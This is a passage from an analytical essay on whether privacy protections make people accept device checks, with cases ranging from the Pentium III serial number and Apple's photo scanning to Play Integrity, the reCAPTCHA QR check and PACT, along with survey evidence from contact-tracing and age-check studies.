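An older dispute shows that people who value control sometimes give it up. In the 2010s, film services demanded that browsers include a closed component to prevent copying, under a standard called Encrypted Media Extensions. It was highly controversial, but every major browser eventually included it. Educated Guesswork, whose author worked at Mozilla at the time, recalls that Mozilla agreed because other browsers were going to support the component, and Firefox users who wanted to watch films would otherwise switch.

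Users could see at once what they gained from that component, whereas WEI's benefits to them were mostly indirect. Websites would have had less fraud and might have passed on the savings or shown fewer CAPTCHAs. EFF compared WEI to handcuffing every customer in a shop to reduce theft. WEI's critics were probably most concerned about control, but the history of film copying suggests that the outcome also depends on what people get in return.

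### Who took part in the argument

The protest against Web Environment Integrity was a poor measure of public opinion. Only 22 people wrote in the mailing-list thread between May and the withdrawal announcement, and most of them worked with software. Many more protested elsewhere, but nobody ran a representative survey of ordinary web users. People who would have welcomed fewer bots or CAPTCHAs had little reason to follow a discussion among browser engineers. The loudest critics, Brave, Vivaldi and Mozilla, also compete with Chrome, and Vivaldi's article ended by inviting readers to download its browser. These commercial interests don't make their arguments wrong.

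Some people wanted the project to continue. Tom Jones, who worked on digital wallets, was disappointed by the withdrawal. He had warned that without the project, services that need to trust the user's software would move from browsers to apps. Byers remained optimistic about finding an acceptable way to reduce fake traffic on the web.

Part of the anger was about Google itself. One participant said Chrome had more than 65 per cent of users, and both Snyder and Vivaldi listed earlier Google proposals that they considered harmful. The same design from an organisation with a small browser and no advertising business might have met less hostility. It would also have been less dangerous, because few websites could have insisted on it. A government that required checks on every processor would have even more power to insist than Google had, but not the same commercial motive. WEI is therefore better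 evidence of which objections such a plan would face than of how many people would share them.

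## Do privacy guarantees make people accept device checks?

People have not reliably accepted schemes with good privacy protections, though poor privacy contributed to the failure of at least one scheme. This answer is tentative because the evidence comes from a few public disputes, which differ in many ways besides privacy, and from surveys and experiments on contact tracing and age checks rather than device checks.

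### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would contain a unique serial number that software could read and websites could receive. Intel made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors at the time, according to Associated Press' *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999). Intel wanted shops and customers to feel safer exchanging sensitive data. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, gave the example of customers who arrange for their bank to accept transactions only from their own PC. Companies could also have used the number to track their computers.

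The serial number had no privacy protection. Any two websites that received it could have matched their visitors, whereas a cookie, the small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, is useless to other sites. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) quotes Barry Steinhardt, a director of the civil liberties group, comparing the serial number to a Social Security number for computers.

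On 25 January two campaign groups called for a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Four hours later Intel promised to turn the number off by default on chips it had not yet made, and to give owners of existing chips free software to turn it off. But David Banisar, from one of the two groups, pointed out that websites could still demand the number as a condition of entry. The ACLU and three other groups told Intel that they objected to the number whether it was on or off by default.

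The off switch was also unreliable. Under Intel's recommendations, the number would be readable from when a PC started until a program in Windows turned it off. Gladman noted that any other installed program could run during start-up and read the number before then. But Gladman did not oppose serial numbers in principle. Gladman thought the real issue was who had the right to accept the risk, and Intel had made that decision for the owners.

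Intel left the number out of its next processor. An anonymous Intel source told McCullagh (2000), in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID*, that the number's benefits did not outweigh the damage to the company's reputation. A week later, in The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), Intel officially denied that it had acted because of pressure from privacy groups, and said better technologies were emerging from the industry group that designed the TPM. Microsoft had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

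One reason for that lack of interest, according to Schneier's *Intel's Processor ID*, was that an attacker could easily alter the software that read the number, so a website could not trust the number it received. The protest probably mattered, but Intel was giving up a feature few of its customers wanted.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos their owners uploaded to iCloud. The scan would have examined an owner's files, whereas a device check examines software. But it too would have made a personal device report on whether its owner followed a rule, and Apple used elaborate cryptography to protect everyone who did. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the process:

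1. The phone stores an unreadable list of fingerprints of known images, supplied by child safety organisations.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its fingerprint, which stays the same if somebody crops or resizes the image. It compares the fingerprint with the list using private set intersection, a technique that hides the result from the phone and hides photos that don't match from Apple.
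3. The phone uploads an encrypted voucher with the photo. Apple cannot open any of an account's vouchers until the account has reached a set number of matches.
4. Apple's staff then look at the matching images. If they confirm the match, they close the account and report it to a US child protection centre.

Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would mean less than one mistake every thousand years. The estimate did not rule out deliberate attacks. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of this kind of scanning, reports that researchers soon recovered a pre-release version of the fingerprint program and published tools for making images with matching fingerprints.

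Child safety groups welcomed the plan, and Thorn's *Apple's expanded child protections and the future of digital child protection* (2021) praised both its privacy protections and its purpose. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) later defended on-device scanning in general, arguing that the risks were not unprecedented and that users themselves would benefit, for example by not receiving such images unasked.

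Opponents focused on the list, which owners could not read. *Bugs in our Pockets* asks what Apple would do if a government presented its own list. EFF expected governments to demand searches for censored material, and delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Apple delayed the plan, then dropped it in late 2022.

When a child safety campaign asked Apple to reconsider, Apple (2023) replied that it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. It said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, and that building the system for one government could bring demands from others. Apple had promised in 2021 that the cryptography would protect users, but in 2023 it made largely the same arguments as its critics.

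The photo plan shows that strong cryptography may not be enough to win acceptance. Many critics thought the privacy protection would not last, so the plan's reception doesn't show that people cared little about privacy. An owner's photos would have stayed private only while the list remained limited to abuse images. The list of approved software in a device check raises a similar problem, but changing it would normally lock owners out rather than expose their files.

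### Why Apple's tokens caused little protest

In 2022, while its photo-scanning plan was still on hold, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which hide the device's identity from websites. iPhone owners saw fewer CAPTCHAs and other visitors saw the same ones as before, so nobody had an obvious loss to complain about.

Most iPhone owners have probably never heard of the tokens, because the phone obtains and presents them in the background, so their lack of protest is weak evidence that they approve. People who follow the subject are less content. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes the makers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, who say the tokens are one of the ways Apple and Google are locking out competing hardware and operating systems. But Tsai also quotes an app developer, Simon Støvring, who welcomed Apple's app checks coming to the Mac because they would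 protect the servers behind an app's AI and sharing features.

### Play Integrity in banks, cars and government apps

Google's Play Integrity service gives app developers no device number or account name. The protests against it come mainly from people whose phones fail the check, and the number of apps that use it has grown:

- **Cars.** In 2026 Volkswagen's app stopped working for owners with GrapheneOS. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the app relies on security-relevant components and certified Android standards. GrapheneOS asked Volkswagen owners to respond with one-star reviews, according to Antipov (2026), in *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*.
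- **Banking.** In August GrapheneOS accused Revolut of blocking its users again. Revolut cited security, but its app still supported Android 9, which dates from 2018, as Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports.
- **Contactless payment.** Google Wallet does not let GrapheneOS users pay in shops. Alternatives exist in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, describes few options in North America, where about 35 per cent of the system's users live.
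- **Government.** In February 2025 users asked the developers of the European Union's digital identity wallet to remove the check, which shut out GrapheneOS and some older phones. The EU's age verification app met the same objection.

The fullest explanation from an adopter concerns Wero, a European payment system that Dutch banks build into their apps. Since mid-October 2026, ASN Bank customers with uncertified phones have reported that they can open the app and see their accounts but sometimes cannot pay with Wero. anoni.net's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collected these reports and found no public announcement from the bank.

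ASN and Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative (EPI), gave the reasons in letters that customers posted online, according to the article's Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026). ASN wrote that alternative systems bypass or replace the protections built into standard ones, so it could not guarantee safe payments. It was looking into supporting them but promised nothing. EPI wrote that Android's own attestation can prove that a key is in secure hardware, but not that the app and operating system are intact. Play Integrity combines evidence about all three in one signed token that the bank's server can check.

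EPI's argument is only partly convincing, because a service can use Android's own attestations to recognise and accept an alternative operating system, as A-SIT Plus explains. The bank must then choose and maintain a list of accepted systems, whereas Google's service does that work for it. EPI acknowledged that concentrating on the most widely used phones might exclude people who prefer others. Customers also report that they can still make Wero payments on GrapheneOS with the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26.

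GrapheneOS argues that an old certified phone without recent security updates can pass the check while its own up-to-date system fails. This is a fair criticism of the check as a measure of security. But a bank may mainly want to stop fraudsters from altering its app, and even an outdated phone can provide some evidence that the app is genuine.

### A device check in Firefox

Mozilla opposed Web Environment Integrity in 2023 and criticised Apple's tokens in June 2026. That same month, *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026) reported that Mozilla had added Play Integrity to its own browser.

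Mozilla said it wanted to limit how much people use Firefox's AI tools, which run on servers. The browser gets a token from Google and sends it to Mozilla's server. Mozilla can then reserve the tools for unmodified copies of Firefox that came from Google Play and run on certified phones. Otherwise, a program could pose as thousands of copies of Firefox and use the AI models at Mozilla's expense.

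Firefox still runs on uncertified phones, so their owners can use the web without passing the check. Mozilla had also said it was willing to explore less restrictive kinds of attestation. Sneddon still found unease among supporters of open-source software, many of whom use Firefox to avoid Google. Mozilla, a prominent opponent of device checks, had found one useful for protecting its own servers.

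### Scanning a code to prove you are human

Google's reCAPTCHA provides the CAPTCHAs on many websites. In April 2026 Google announced a successor that can show a suspicious visitor a QR code to scan with a phone. To scan it, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, the Google software that systems such as GrapheneOS leave out, and CyberInsider reports that an iPhone must be fairly modern. According to Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, the public noticed the requirement after a Reddit user pointed out a support page.

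Google presents the new system as a way to prevent fraud and verify visitors more reliably. *Adiós a los semáforos* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Qué!, says the change came because AI had made the old picture puzzles useless. If bots can solve the puzzles, websites need a replacement. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, does not think the software requirement is a great problem for most Android owners. Visitors could still reach other challenges through small icons, though the storage company MEGA warned that Google might remove those challenges.

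In a July article for EFF, *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) attacked the system. Doctorow argued that a browser should act for its user, who may want to block advertisements or change a page's colours to read it safely, and that a device works against its owner if it describes itself to websites in ways the owner cannot override. EFF called the new check as bad as Web Environment Integrity and warned that it would make it much easier for apps and services to block independent versions of Android.

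EFF's fears about ad blockers apply more to the 2023 proposal than to the QR check, because the check examines the phone that scans the code, which may not be the device showing the web page. EFF's warning about independent versions of Android is better supported, since Google's support page lists the software requirement. It is less clear how much hardware attestation the check involves. EFF and GrapheneOS describe it as attestation, but CyberInsider notes that Google has not publicly presented it that way.

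Google was also testing another challenge, in which a visitor waves at a webcam and software analyses the movement. In principle this could work with any operating system, but it requires a video of the visitor's hand. People who care more about control than privacy might therefore prefer it to the QR code.

### Criticism of PACT

PACT, the anonymous token system announced in June 2026, does not require a certified device. Its supporters stressed the drawbacks of existing defences. In Cloudflare's announcement, Ilya Grigorik of Shopify said that any extra challenge can make a shopper abandon a purchase, and Bobby Holley of Mozilla said that automated traffic was pushing websites towards paywalls and identity checks. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* cites Cloudflare's figure that bots make 58 per cent of requests for web content.

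The blog ai.rud.is accepts that PACT's cryptography is sound but objects that a few companies could decide whose tokens count. It also cites a criticism of the 58 per cent figure, which covers only web pages. Across all traffic, people still account for about two-thirds of requests.

Its main argument is that an optional token can become compulsory without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose a website gets 1,000 visits from people and 500 from bots, and bots cannot obtain tokens. If 10 per cent of the people's visits come with a token, 900 visits from people and 500 from bots come without one, so people make up 64 per cent of visits without tokens. If 95 per cent do, only 50 of the people's visits lack a token, and that share falls to 9 per cent. The website then has good reason to block all visits without a token, including those from researchers, web archives and users of unusual browsers.

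The design that followed in July addresses part of this, because any organisation can vouch for its users. But each website, or the company that moderates access for it, decides which organisations to trust, and few may trust a small one. The blog suggests an appeals process for people who are refused tokens, and a commitment never to penalise visitors without them. The commitment would be hard to keep, because websites that broke it would block more bots.

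### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did it hide the user? | Could the user refuse? | Who decided what was approved? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III serial number, 1999 | No | Yes, but the off switch was unreliable | Nobody, since the number passed no judgement | Intel turned it off by default, then left it out of its next chip |
| Apple's photo scanning, 2021 | Yes, unless an account had enough matches | Yes, by not using iCloud Photos | Apple and child safety organisations | Apple dropped it |
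| Private Access Tokens, 2022 | Yes, from websites | Yes, usually by solving a CAPTCHA | Apple | Still in use, with little protest |
| Web Environment Integrity, 2023 | Partly, since some tokens would have been traceable | Only if websites admitted visitors without tokens | Checkers such as Google, and websites | Google dropped it |
| Play Integrity in apps, to 2026 | From developers, but not from Google | Only by giving up the app or feature | Google, and the developers who choose how strict to be | Spreading despite protests |
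| reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, 2026 | Unclear | For now, by using another challenge | Google, and Apple for iPhones | In use, with continuing protests |
| PACT, 2026 | Yes, by design | Only if websites admit visitors without tokens | Websites and their moderators | Still in development |

Hiding the user doesn't distinguish the schemes that survived from those that failed. Apple's photo plan failed even though it hid most users well, while Play Integrity lets Google recognise the phone and is spreading. The option to refuse doesn't distinguish them either, since owners could have avoided both the serial number and the photo scan, and both failed. The seven cases in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of privacy.

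### What experiments found

Contact-tracing apps, which warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19, allow a better test because researchers could vary the privacy design and hold everything else constant. *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (Li, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,963 people in the United States whose demographics resembled the national population. Each person read a description of one app, chosen at random, and said whether they would install it. The descriptions differed in the app's privacy design, use of location and provider, and in which security risk they mentioned, if any.

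| Privacy design | Saw a risk to their privacy or security | Would install the app |
|---|---|---|
| Matching takes place on the phones | 52.7% | 58.4% |
| A central server uses anonymous identifiers | 52.5% | 60.1% |
| A central server knows users' identities | 59.1% | 58.4% |

People noticed the difference in privacy, but it hardly changed what they intended to do. With about 650 people for each design, chance alone could produce a gap of around five percentage points in the last column. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

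People's views of an app's benefits, and of how many others would install it, explained more of their decisions than their views of its risks did. Willingness to install was 57.1 per cent for apps that did not use location and 61.1 per cent for apps that uploaded infected users' locations to identify places where infections were common, even though more people saw a risk in the second type.

Warning people that somebody might use their data for another purpose did lower their willingness, from 60.1 to 55.3 per cent, but a warning about data breaches made almost no difference. Opponents of Apple's photo scanning also feared a change of purpose, so a promise about future use may matter more than a technical description of how the system hides people's identities today.

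An earlier US study, *Decentralized is not risk-free* (2020), asked people about several designs and found that they were more willing to install centralised ones. Li and colleagues point out that this result may be biased, because the study warned people that others might identify infected users of a decentralised app but did not mention that a central database could leak.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the experiment, 58.9 per cent of people said they would install the app they read about, but the actual adoption rates that Li and colleagues cite ranged from 0.2 per cent in the Philippines to 21.6 per cent in Australia.

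### Support for a rule and willingness to comply

Age checks are closer to compulsory device checks, because people who refuse them can lose access to a service. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues reviewed surveys, most of them representative, from several countries in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). In 2021, 78 per cent of Australian adults supported a government requirement for age checks on pornography. In a 2025 British poll, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37 per cent said they would prove their age to use social media and 19 per cent to use a dating app.

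Privacy design seems to affect how comfortable people feel with a check. In a 2024 Australian study, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official identity card and 38 per cent with a face scan or voice recording. Every age group was most comfortable with tokens that confirm a person's age without revealing anything else. This finding is the best evidence that anonymous proofs could make a compulsory check more acceptable. But the methods also differ in convenience and familiarity, and people who feel comfortable with a method may still object to having to use it.

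Neither group of studies involved a rule about software. Contact-tracing apps were voluntary, addressed an emergency and left people free to modify their phones. An age check verifies a fact about the person, and people who fail it cannot pass by replacing their operating system. A more direct experiment would describe a device check to randomly chosen people and vary three things separately: whether the check hides the owner's identity, whether it rejects modified devices and whether owners who refuse it lose access to something important.

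### Privacy, control or lack of choice?

The recent disputes are more about control than privacy. GrapheneOS, EFF and PACT's critics all object to companies deciding which devices or people can take part, and better anonymity would not change that. But the Pentium III serial number blocked no software, and people objected because it identified them. Good privacy may prevent protests about identification but not protests about control. These conclusions apply only to people who protest. The contact-tracing experiment suggests that a typical user may care more about what a system does for them than about its privacy design.

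Publicity seems to affect whether people object more than what they see on their screens. Some examples do suggest that people object only to changes they can see. The Newtown Bee pointed out in 1999 that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers on its processors, which caused no comparable boycott. Apple's tokens work out of sight, and most people learn about Play Integrity only when an app rejects them. But the photo scan would also have been invisible to nearly everyone, and people objected because Apple announced it and experts explained what it could do.

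Much of the apparent acceptance of device checks comes from a lack of alternatives. EPI plans to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, with Wero by the end of 2027. A customer with an uncertified phone may then have to change phones, banks or payment methods. Someone who buys a certified phone for this reason complies with the check but may not agree to it.

The number of organisations involved may matter too. Intel, Apple and Google could each end a disputed plan with one decision, and their plans had few established users. Banks, car makers and governments each decide separately, for their own reasons, to use Play Integrity, so a protest that persuades one of them leaves the check in place everywhere else.

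People's use of a device check doesn't show that they consent to it. To consent, people must know about the check and be able to refuse it without losing something they need. Most users of Apple's tokens probably don't know about them, and many people who fail Play Integrity's check have no easy substitute for the app. Contact-tracing apps met both conditions where they were voluntary, and most people did not install them. If a law required every processor to pass a check, nearly everyone would use it, whether or not they accepted it.
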